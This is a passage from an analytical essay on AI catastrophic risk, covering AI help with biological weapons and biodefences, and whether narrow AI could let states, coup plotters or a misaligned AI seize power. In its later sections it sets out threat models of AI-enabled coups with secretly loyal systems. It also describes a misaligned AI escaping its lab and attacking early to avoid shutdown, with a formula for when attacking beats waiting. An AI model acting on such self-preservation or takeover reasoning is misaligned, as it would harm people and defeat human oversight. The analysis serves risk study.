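This record is reassuring about trained biologists, but less so about a world in which many more people have their abilities. Suppose that 200,000 people have the skill and one of them carries out an attack every 25 years. If AI gave the same skill to 20 million people with the same inclinations, that rate would produce a hundred attacks in 25 years. The number could be far lower if, as Amodei concedes is possible, most disturbed people lack the patience for a project that takes months. It could be higher if scientific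 training selects for stable people. In either case, it depends on how much skill AI can transfer.

### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on five tasks that modelled parts of the process of producing a virus. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

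The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. People with AI tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of those steps were each completed by a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI.

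Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching. The models made technical mistakes that a beginner was unlikely to notice. By the end, the people who had AI thought it was less useful than they had in the second week, while those without it had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining the data from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that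 models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The trial is compatible with a doubling but makes a tripling unlikely, at least for beginners using the models in the trial.

Even a modest benefit could compound over a long project. Suppose that a project has five steps and a beginner has a 20% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If AI raises the chance at each step by a factor of 1.4, to 28%, the chance of completing all five rises more than fivefold, to about 1 in 600. That is still small for one person, but it matters if thousands try. The trial didn't show this compounding, but only nine people completed the core tasks, so it could hardly have detected it.

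The trial can't show how much later models would help the same people. Newer models make fewer technical mistakes, and their users have more practice getting good answers. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since future users might also have specialised software or automated laboratory equipment. On the other hand, the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks.

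### What Anthropic found in its later models

Anthropic has two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower, CB-1, concerns help with known weapons, and the higher, CB-2, concerns help with new ones, which normally require rare expertise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic found that the model's remaining weaknesses limited its ability to replace scarce human experts.

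In November, Anthropic judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise that gave participants 16 hours to work on a research problem with the model's help. One of the two problems concerned bacteriophages. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

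The ideas were much less impressive, and no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it presented small variations on existing work as newer than they were. An expert team could therefore save a lot of time with it, but would still have to use its own judgement.

Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agrees with the decision about Mythos 5.2 but objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have changed it. He also doubts that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. That worry is reasonable, because the threshold depends on an overall judgement. If a later model stopped overrating weak ideas, the time it already saves would become much more dangerous.

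The known cases of suspicious use involve scientists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers accounts the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, and Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that five of the cases involved biological research. In one, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. The scientists had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work, but the company wasn't certain of their aims. Trained scientists with laboratories already have much of what the beginners in the trial lacked, so the trial is a poor guide to how much AI would help scientists.

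None of the five cases involved Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong restrictions on biology, while biomedical organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

Amodei puts the filters that detect and block weapons-related answers at close to 5% of the cost of running some models. The filters also obstruct legitimate research. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85% in August because too many of those blocked were harmless. Virology and toxicology stayed off limits, so a vaccine researcher without special access might still have got no help.

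Safeguards of this kind are also voluntary. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that no law required Anthropic to block the five cases. A company would save money by removing its filters, and users of open-weight models can remove the restrictions themselves. Other defences therefore have to work even when the attacker has an unrestricted AI.

### Screening orders for DNA

A protein design does no harm until someone makes the protein. Researchers usually buy the DNA they need from specialist companies, many of which check orders for dangerous sequences. Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, call this stage a key choke point because it turns a digital design into a physical set of instructions.

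Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether AI could undermine these checks in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025). They used AI to generate variants of hazardous proteins (more than 75,000, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*) and ran them through existing screening software. The software detected the variants inconsistently and missed thousands.

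Horvitz says in *The Paraphrase Project* that the researchers then worked with four DNA synthesis companies to test and correct the software. Donlon reports for the engineering site GlobalSpec that, in a second trial, the corrected tools caught 97% of the variants the team considered most dangerous. This isn't a detection rate for all 75,000 variants.

The study tested whether software could recognise the designs, but not whether the designs would work. The variants were computer predictions, and some that escaped detection might have been harmless. The corrected tools look for relatives of proteins already known to be dangerous. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert said it will be harder to predict the danger of proteins that nobody has seen before.

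Even excellent screening software doesn't help if suppliers don't use it. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. When he wrote, the United States had no federal requirement to screen orders. An attacker needs only one supplier, so extending adequate checks to the weakest companies would probably help more than raising the best tools from 97% to 99%.

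Screening is still one of the quicker defences to improve, because a software update takes effect at every company that installs it. AI can help with screening by predicting what an unfamiliar protein does. The remaining defences deal with a pathogen that someone has already released.

| Defence | Has to know the pathogen first? | What AI speeds up | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order screening | Usually | Recognising dangerous designs | Getting every supplier to screen |
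| Early detection | No, if it looks for anything unusual | Analysing samples | Setting up collection sites and deciding to act |
| Cleaner indoor air | No | Very little | Fitting equipment in buildings |
| Vaccines | Yes | Design | Trials, manufacture and distribution |

### Noticing an outbreak early

Doctors may not notice a new disease until many patients have fallen ill. Monitoring the environment can give an earlier warning. For example, laboratories can read the genetic material in sewage and look for sequences that are new or spreading unusually fast, which can reveal even a pathogen that isn't on any watchlist.

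The outbreak above doubles every five days, so detecting it on day 30 instead of day 50 means dealing with 6,400 infections instead of about 102,000. Early detection helps even more if people are infectious for weeks before they feel ill, because hospitals would then be slow to notice the outbreak.

Small delays can waste much of this advantage. Suppose a system detects a virus in a city of a million once 1,000 people have caught it, which takes about 17 days. If the laboratory takes another ten days to process the sample, there are roughly 4,000 infections by the time anyone sees the result. AI can shorten the analysis and pick out suspicious sequences, but people still have to collect and transport the samples.

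A warning also has no effect until someone acts on it. A government might hesitate to close an airport over an unusual genetic sequence found in sewage, particularly if the last two alarms were false. Running costs are another difficulty, because a monitoring network has to operate every week even though an attack may never happen. The network's usefulness against natural epidemics makes the expense easier to justify.

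### Cleaning indoor air

Many respiratory diseases spread mainly indoors. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light can reduce how much live virus people breathe in. Far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that barely penetrates the skin, has inactivated most airborne microbes in laboratory tests. It can produce a little ozone, so rooms still need ventilation.

In a room where the air mixes well, the concentration of infectious particles settles at

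*C* = *G* / (*k* × *V*).

Here *G* is the number of particles that people breathe out each hour, *V* is the volume of the room, and *k* is the number of room volumes of air cleaned each hour. If ventilation gives *k* = 2 and lamps add 10, *k* rises to 12 and the concentration falls to a sixth. If the risk of infection is proportional to the amount of virus inhaled, it falls by about the same factor.

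Whether this stops an epidemic depends on how many buildings have the equipment. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If half of these infections happen in rooms with cleaner air, and the risk there falls to a sixth, the average drops to 3 × (0.5 + 0.5/6), or 1.75. The disease still spreads, though more slowly. If 90% happen in such rooms, the average is 3 × (0.1 + 0.9/6), or 0.75, and the outbreak dies out.

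No country has installed far-UVC widely enough to test this on a real epidemic. The calculation also ignores infections between people who stand close together, which cleaning the air in the rest of the room may not prevent. But unlike a vaccine, air cleaning works from the first day against a pathogen nobody has identified.

Its main drawback is the time and money needed to equip schools, offices, trains and homes. Equipping a million rooms at $1,000 each, for instance, would cost $1 billion before maintenance. AI might help engineers design better lamps or decide where to put them, but electricians would still have to install them.

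### Making vaccines faster

Vaccines are the clearest example of where AI can save time and where it can't. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators first authorised it that December. Designing the vaccine instantly would have shortened those eleven months by only about 1%.

Most of the remaining time went on trials and preparing to manufacture the vaccine. After authorisation, distributing it took many more months. AI could help indirectly by choosing designs that are more likely to succeed in trials, or by finding problems in production. But it can't make volunteers' immune systems respond faster, and regulators will want to observe people for some time before they approve a new vaccine for everyone.

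The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international organisation that funds vaccine research, aims to cut the wait for a new vaccine to 100 days. This would be a huge improvement, but an unchecked outbreak that started with 100 infections and doubled every five days could infect a hundred million people in that time. Fast vaccines therefore work best alongside measures that slow the spread of the disease. If cleaner air and other precautions lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, the same outbreak would reach only 3,200 infections by day 100.

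Researchers can also do much of the work before an attack, by developing vaccines against the most likely agents, testing production methods and keeping factories ready. These preparations would be less useful against a truly new agent. Amodei's most extreme example is mirror life, organisms built from molecules with the opposite handedness to those of ordinary life. Existing enzymes might be unable to break them down. In 2024 scientists warned that mirror bacteria could plausibly be created within one to a few decades. Amodei fears that an AI far more capable than today's could shorten that time.

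### Whether defence could gain the advantage

Amodei considers it "conceivable" that better technology will eventually shift the balance in biology towards defence. Until then, he expects the main protection to be safeguards that stop people from making a weapon. He lists early detection, air purification, protective equipment and faster vaccines as worth developing, but gives no estimate of how well they would work or what they would cost. He is more hopeful about computer security, where he thinks defenders might keep up with attackers if they invest enough.

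His argument for the asymmetry depends on defenders having to organise their response after the attack. It applies well to vaccines and treatments but much less to clean air, because air-cleaning equipment is already running when the pathogen arrives. If standing defences keep the average number of new infections per case below one, the pathogen's ability to copy itself no longer helps the attacker much.

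This threshold plays a role similar to saturation in software, but it varies by disease. In the example with 90% coverage, air cleaning cut transmission to a quarter. That would stop a disease that normally spreads to three people per case. But measles can spread to twelve in a population without immunity, and it would still spread to three people per case, so defenders would also need vaccines or other measures. Air cleaning would do nothing against a toxin in food or a disease that spreads by touch.

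The defences that best address Amodei's argument are the ones AI speeds up least. A better model can improve a design tool or a screening program within months, whereas equipping most of a country's buildings could easily take ten years. A government that waited for proof that AI had made biological attacks easy would probably start too late.

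## Whether narrow AI alone could bring about a takeover

For AI short of AGI to bring about a takeover by itself, four premises have to be true:

1. An intermediate system gives one actor great superiority in some field, such as hacking or finding submarines.
2. This superiority is enough to defeat or coerce everyone else.
3. Nobody else can copy or counter it in time.
4. The actor can then keep power.

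A takeover can't be more likely than the least likely premise it depends on. If an actor has only a 2% chance of keeping power, the chance of a takeover is at most 2%, however good the actor's hacking is.

If the first three premises hold for an actor, it has a decisive strategic advantage, a term that *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* traces to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Whether anything weaker than AGI could give such an advantage depends on the actor, because a state, a small group within a state and a misaligned AI face different obstacles.

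### A "nanny" built from narrow AI

*Narrow AI Nanny* (Turchin, about 2018) describes how a state might take over the world with narrow AI. Turchin starts from the pessimistic assumption that nobody knows how to build a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability, and that nobody can stop every laboratory in the world from trying. Goertzel had proposed an "AI nanny" that would watch over humanity and prevent such projects, but it was itself superintelligent and so would be just as hard to control. Turchin wants to build the nanny from narrow systems that people direct.

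In the plan, a government first gains an advantage through narrow AI and makes sure that the advantage is real. It then uses this advantage to take over the world and sets up "AI police" to watch every research centre that could build a dangerous AI. Finally, it bans advanced AI research or lets it continue slowly along some safe path. Turchin thinks this would most likely start in an intelligence agency of a nuclear superpower, such as America's NSA. Such an agency has money, secret data and skilled mathematicians, and it can read everyone else's published research without publishing its own. Turchin doesn't recommend the plan and writes that "there is nothing good" about it.

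One of Turchin's historical examples is the bombe, the machine that Alan Turing designed to help break Germany's Enigma cipher in the Second World War. It could do only one job, but it gave the Allies a great advantage in information. They could also tell that they were ahead, because Germany went on using the cipher. Turchin thinks knowing this matters a great deal, since a state that doesn't know what its rivals have can't tell whether its own advantage is decisive. The Soviet Union created this kind of doubt in 1947, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, by hinting that the bomb was no longer a secret. Turchin therefore wants the government to achieve superiority in surveillance first. It could later use the same tools to police AI research, whereas a program that was good only at planning nuclear wars would be useless for that.

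The bombe is also a good example of the limits of superiority in one field. It helped the Allies read German messages for years, but they still needed millions of soldiers to win the war.

Turchin concedes that a program that could play out a war like a board game would need a near-perfect model of the world, which probably requires AGI. He also concedes that a government would have to combine several narrow systems, and that its advantage might last no more than a year. He borrows a distinction from Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI risk, between a decisive strategic advantage and a smaller "major strategic advantage", and puts most of his own examples in the smaller class. A smaller advantage is riskier to use and requires more violence. Within about a year, the government would have to subdue every rival and put inspectors or monitoring software into the world's laboratories. Turchin warns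 that the attempt could start a world war if the government overestimated its lead.

### Nuclear retaliation

The greatest obstacle for such a government is that its rivals could destroy its cities. A country has a second-strike capability if it could still launch a devastating nuclear attack after suffering one. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to take this capability away. He uses "AGI" for everything from today's language models to superintelligence, so his argument also covers intermediate AI.

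Economic growth from AI would not be enough to let one nuclear power rule another. Before nuclear weapons, an attacker usually had to defeat a country's army to be able to destroy its cities. A nuclear-armed country can destroy its enemy's cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares intense conflict between great powers in the past to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter most. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A poor country can outbid a rich one if it cares more about the outcome, and most governments care more about their own survival than their enemies care about removing them.

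Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, reached a similar view in an article for *Foreign Affairs*. They discussed it with Luisa Rodriguez on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which recorded the interview in November 2025. A state could undermine a rival's second strike by destroying all its weapons at once, by disabling the networks that carry orders to them, or by shooting down the missiles that the rival launches in return. AI could help with each task, but the rival could also respond:

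| Task for the attacker | How AI could help | How the rival could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Find submarines | Combine faint signals from thousands of sensors | Jam sensors, or play recordings of submarines as decoys |
| Find missile launchers on trucks | Search satellite images quickly | Build decoys, cover roads with netting, drive faster |
| Disable command networks | Find and exploit flaws in software | Disconnect systems from outside networks |
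| Stop surviving missiles | Improve tracking, make interceptors cheaper | Build more missiles, or deliver bombs by other means |

Submarines are especially hard to find. They can stay underwater for months across tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Modern ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Winter-Levy points out that a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so the attacker has to destroy them all at the same moment. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 60% chance of destroying all ten. Even at 99% each, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one survives.

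The launchers on trucks are more vulnerable to AI. Armed forces already collect more images and signals than their analysts can study, and AI is good at tasks like searching many images for a known vehicle. It might shrink the search area by orders of magnitude. But many countermeasures are cheap and need no advanced technology, so a country doesn't have to match its rival's AI to counter it.

Command networks may be an attacker's most promising target. A missile can't reach leaders in a bunker 700 metres underground, but hackers might cut the bunker off from the weapons. Progress in hacking since Fearon wrote makes this more worrying. He proposes disconnecting nuclear systems from other networks much more rigorously and combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. The tables would give some protection if an AI found a weakness in the encryption. Even if the attack succeeded,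 the rival could eventually repair its network, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before then.

All these tasks also have to succeed on the first try. An AI that attacks a computer network can usually try again after a failure, but nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real target. Fearon doubts that anyone could estimate such a strike's chance of success, since it would depend on thousands of uncertain steps. A general can also choose between plans by tossing a coin in private, and an AI with no information about the toss can't predict the result.

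Missile defence also doesn't stop bombs that are delivered in other ways. Smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and they might do the same with small nuclear devices. Russia has responded to American missile defences by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean. Perfect missile defence would therefore push rivals towards other ways of delivering bombs, some of which would be more dangerous in peacetime than missiles.

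Rivals might not respond in time if AI progress were very fast. Winter-Levy distinguishes between changes that rivals can see and those they can't. A country's rivals will notice if it fills the ocean with sensors, but if it gets much better at analysing data it already collects, they may not know that their submarines have become easier to find. This could create a dangerous period in which one side has a real advantage and the other has done nothing about it.

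The leaders of the stronger state would still have to trust the AI's findings. Lalwani imagines someone telling the American president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might well doubt this, and acting on it would mean launching hundreds or thousands of warheads based on an untested claim. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only nuclear power, but it didn't attack the Soviet Union. Its leaders didn't want another war and thought the public wouldn't tolerate such an attack. Even complete technological superiority may not bring political control, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

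### Whether AI could make a first strike affordable

Pimpale (2026) reaches a more alarming conclusion in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He thinks disarming strikes have been out of reach because of their cost, not because they are physically impossible. Suppose one country can build another missile for $1 million, and a rival that wants protection from retaliation must spend $10 million on an interceptor to stop it. The rival can't afford to keep up, but it could if AI made interceptors cheap enough.

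Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leading country might then be able to afford radar satellites to spot submarine wakes, lasers to detect submarines up to 200 metres down, and underwater drones to follow them. It might also put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit. More accurate missiles could destroy their targets with smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands. Leaders might consider such a strike even if they would never order one that killed millions.

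A tenfold fall would cut the interceptor's price to $1 million, which only matches the missile's. In Pimpale's illustration, the price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. His evidence also comes partly from the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 31% to 51% of their money on making products and providing services, and the rest on research and administration. If AI did all the research and administration for free and other costs stayed the same, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. Pimpale partly answers this by saying that AI would also make components and factory engineering cheaper, but a tenfold fall would require savings in nearly everything.

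He also assumes that the other country's costs stay the same. If that country's weaker AI cut the price of a missile to $200,000, a $1 million interceptor would again cost five times as much as its target. The leading country would therefore need to keep a large lead for the years it takes to build and launch all this equipment, and its rivals would see the launches. In computer security, the best freely available models trail the leading ones by only about half a year. One country could conceivably gain a much longer lead if its AI research sped up dramatically, but by then it might well have AGI.

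### Drones and conventional wars

A state could still use intermediate AI to win wars against countries without nuclear weapons. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, a disputed region that ethnic Armenians controlled, and have helped Ukraine hold back Russia. If AI lets drones find targets and attack without human pilots, a country could use far more of them at once. Fearon guesses that this will favour defence overall, because troops taking territory must cross open ground, where better sensors and weapons can find them. He also notes that hacking makes commanders less sure that their equipment will work, which should discourage complicated attacks.

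That is a guess about armies with similar technology. A country with autonomous drones could probably overrun a neighbour without them. But someone who wants to control the world also has to defeat the nuclear powers, and drones don't stop a submarine from firing its missiles. So when a state attempts the takeover, the weakest premise is that superiority in some field is enough to defeat or coerce everyone else. The premise that nobody can counter that superiority in time is also doubtful, but it could be more plausible if progress were very fast.

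### Why a mistaken belief is enough for war

Even if Fearon is right, leaders might act on a mistaken belief about the balance, as many did before the First World War. In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that deterrence depends less on the real rate of progress than on what decision-makers think and expect. A government that expected a rival's AI to make it helpless might attack while it still could. Mueller compares this to 1941, when strategic desperation led Japan into a disastrous war. Preventive attacks could also target AI projects themselves.

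AI could also make nuclear war more likely by making governments nervous. A country that fears for its missiles may plan to launch them as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, which leaves only minutes to discover a false alarm. Pimpale expects such changes to begin before anyone has finished building the new weapons. A RAND Corporation paper, described in *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), reached a similar conclusion several years before Pimpale. RAND considered AI-controlled doomsday machines unlikely and worried more that AI would encourage people to take apocalyptic risks.

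A war of this kind could be a worse disaster than many takeovers, but it probably wouldn't leave anybody in control. The risk of such a war gives governments a strong reason to be careful with claims that AI will soon bring world domination, since a rival may believe them.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Nuclear weapons protect a country from foreign conquest but not from its own leaders. They may even protect someone who has seized power illegally, because other countries can't safely remove that person. A small group trying to take over one nuclear-armed country therefore doesn't face nuclear deterrence, which is the main obstacle for a state trying to take over the world.

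The group's main problem is that it needs other people. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but commanders were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains that this dependence also restrains governments in ordinary times, because police and soldiers can refuse particular orders. They can also overthrow a government, or let others do so, if it does too much harm to them or the people they come from.

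Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this restraint in three ways. A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person. The head of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty, which would pass the army's tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for hacking, planning and weapons design until they were strong enough to seize power.

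*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that outsiders might capture an automated army by hacking it. The paper also covers self-coups, in which the people behind the coup are already in office. A president who already commands the army only needs it to keep obeying when they cancel an election.

Plots often fail because somebody talks, so replacing even some of the people with AI could help a plot succeed. Suppose each person in a plot has a 1% chance of giving it away. If the plot needs 1,000 people, the chance that it stays secret is about 0.004%. If AI does enough of the work that the plot needs only 50 people, the chance is 61%. The leader could also choose 50 people far more carefully than 1,000.

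Davidson and his colleagues are mainly concerned with AI that is more broadly capable than people, and intermediate AI helps a plotter less. A language model can sort intercepted messages, draft decrees and pick out likely opponents. It can't guard a television station, and armed drones that might do so still need people to load, repair and transport them, all of whom can refuse. Armed forces could change this before AGI by buying large numbers of autonomous weapons, which would only have to do a few military tasks well. An army that was 90% automated might be enough for a coup even if none of its machines could do other kinds of work, such as an office job.

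Other armed groups are a further obstacle. Many rulers divide their forces among rival organisations so that no commander can take over alone, a practice called counterbalancing. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) applies the idea to AI, but adds that the division works only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. For example, five security services don't balance one another if the same company can switch off the AI in all of them.

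Once a group had taken power, AI would help it stay there. A secret police force needs many informers and analysts, and AI can do much of their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a sufficiently advanced system might let a government predict unrest and stop it before it puts any pressure on those in charge. Samuel Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, nevertheless considers a permanent totalitarian regime that spreads across the world implausible. He notes that totalitarian states are rare and thinks a modest increase in authoritarianism is more likely. He says his judgements rest on intuition, and they concern the whole world. Keeping control of a single country is much easier, and several dictatorships have managed it for decades without AI.

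As with a state, the weakest premise for a small group is that its superiority is enough to overcome everyone else, but here the reason is that AI short of AGI can't yet replace most of the people who might refuse to help. The premise is much weaker for the staff of an AI company, who have no army, than for a head of government who already commands one. It becomes stronger with every soldier or official whom a machine replaces, so this route could become dangerous without any sudden breakthrough.

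A comment on *AI-enabled coups* suggests that people who use AI to seize power might carry out the AI's takeover rather than their own if the AI is misaligned. They have to trust it with that power, and they can't easily use other people to keep it under control at the same time.

### Persuading people instead of replacing them

A group that can't replace soldiers and voters might try to win them over. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) considered whether AI could bring about a kind of takeover by becoming very good at persuasion, without AGI or any machine that has its own goals. For example, a political movement might use such a tool on its recruits and members to make them more and more committed to the cause. People whose goals the tool had shaped would then do all the work. Kokotajlo called the idea speculation and didn't expect an extreme outcome. He thought persuasion tools would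 probably improve slowly, that defences would improve too, and that the result would be a moderate decline in how well society reasons.

Large experiments have since shown that language models can change political opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. On average, a conversation moved people's views by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, and by almost 16 when the researchers combined the most effective methods. More than a third of the effect remained after a month. The models were most persuasive when they packed their arguments with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Tailoring arguments to each person helped much less than many had feared.

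Opinions about candidates seem harder to move, at least in the United States. In Lin and colleagues' *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), a model that argued for Kamala Harris before the 2024 election moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the effects were about 10 points.

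These are large effects for a short conversation, but the participants had agreed to take part and probably paid attention. Suppose a real campaign persuaded 5% of voters to have such a conversation, and one in ten of them changed their vote. The campaign would gain 0.5% of the electorate, which could win it a very close election but wouldn't be enough to let it abolish the next one. Its opponents could use the same models. The experiments fit Kokotajlo's expectation of gradual change better than the idea of a tool that can make anyone believe anything, although they don't test the effect of talking to one AI every day for years.

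Turchin suggests that "in some sense" a takeover using AI has already happened, if one counts the data company Cambridge Analytica's work in the American election of 2016. This stretches the word "takeover" too far, because the winner of that election lost the next one and had to leave office. Fearon thinks that AI is more likely to increase distrust and division than to get huge majorities to agree on whatever its owner wants. Division can weaken a society's defences against takeover, but it doesn't put any particular person in charge.

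Persuasion could be more useful to a group that is already attempting a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* draws on research by Naunihal Singh, who studied coups as coordination problems. Whether military units obey depends partly on visible signs of who is in control and on how much support they expect the plotters to have. A plotter with convincing fake broadcasts and fake messages from other commanders might only have to deceive a few hundred officers for a day. That is much easier than changing the lasting beliefs of millions, and it doesn't require tools much better than today's.

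### A misaligned AI that acts early

A misaligned AI would start without an army or a country, so the usual worry is that it would hide its goals, wait until people depended on it everywhere, and strike when it was sure to win. An AI that could do all this would probably be an AGI or close to it. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025), Barten and Martin describe another possibility, which they call a "blitz". The AI in this scenario is superhuman in a few fields, such as hacking, and roughly as good as a person at long-term planning, but lacks deep strategic foresight. It attacks during its development or soon afterwards, perhaps after escaping from the laboratory.

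Such an AI might attack power grids, banks and communications, try to sabotage nuclear reactors, have people make known pathogens, or blackmail officials. It would first aim to cause enough chaos and fear that nobody could shut it down. It would then try to gather resources, for example by paying or blackmailing people to build robots.

Barten and Martin give three reasons why an AI might act early, even though waiting until it was stronger would seem more sensible. It may expect its developers to shut it down or delete it, in which case a small chance of success is better than none. It may have a goal short of world takeover and pursue it without thinking through the consequences. Or it may overestimate its chances. They quote the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that a model may have to act "as soon as it has any chance of beating us" if it knows its developers will replace it within months.

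The first reason can be put as a comparison. Let *p* be the chance that an attack succeeds now, *q* the chance that it would succeed later, and *r* the chance that the AI is still running by then. If the AI cares only about taking over, it does better to attack now when

*p* > *r* × *q*.

Suppose an AI would have a 1% chance of success if it attacked now and a 50% chance if it attacked in three years. If it has a 10% chance of surviving that long, waiting gives it a 5% chance overall, so its odds are better if it waits. If it has only a 1% chance of surviving, waiting gives it a 0.5% chance, so its odds are better if it attacks now. Developers who replace their models every few months may therefore make early attacks more likely, though they also give each model less time to prepare.

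The comparison leaves out the AI's other options. *Partial value takeover without world takeover* argues that an AI with unusual values might try to spread them openly, through writing and videos, and that this could serve its goals better than a small chance of total control. Such an AI might prefer even a slight shift towards its goals to a 1% chance of ruling the world. It would also have less reason to attack if it expected its successor to share its goals, or if its developers had credibly promised to store it rather than delete it. But none of this would stop an AI that had misjudged its situation. Today's models still make confident mistakes, so Barten and Martin's third reason may be the most realistic.

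Such an attack would probably fail as a takeover even if it began well. The first premise is plausible, since AI models can already break into hardened test networks and have entered real companies by accident. An AI might also find one field in which success was enough, as Barten and Martin fear. The law would support defenders but also restrict what they could do, while the AI could steal money and take over other people's computers. It might therefore do enormous damage before anyone organised a response.

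Keeping power would be much harder. An AI that isn't an AGI depends on people for some essential work, including keeping its own computers running. Bringing down the power grid could shut down the data centres it needed, and sparing those data centres would show people where to look for it. Threats might make some people cooperate for a while, but the AI would have to supervise them during a crisis it had caused, while governments searched for every copy of it. Building enough robots to replace those people would require factories and chips, and would probably take years.

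The weakest premise in the argument that a misaligned AI could take over is that it could keep power. Doubt about this premise lowers the estimated risk of takeover much more than the expected number of deaths, because an AI that released a pathogen in a hopeless attempt to survive could kill millions of people before its developers switched it off.

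## Whether defences built before AGI could stop a later takeover

Unlike weaker systems, an AGI may not depend on people to keep its computers running. But people would have had some years to prepare before it arrived. People disagree about whether better defences would help much against an attacker far more capable than its makers.

### Hardening and defensive acceleration

Hardening means making the world more difficult to attack, whoever the attacker is. Filtering the air in a town's schools makes the town harder to attack with a virus, and nobody has to know whether a terrorist, a foreign state or an AI might release one. Hunting for terrorists also protects the town, but only from the ones the police find in time.

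Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is the best-known advocate of defensive acceleration, the policy of speeding up protective technologies. Fortune (2023) describes his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wanted people to embrace technology and let markets drive it. Buterin agrees that technology has done enormous good, but he doubts that the profit motive alone will produce enough protection. He calls his alternative "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

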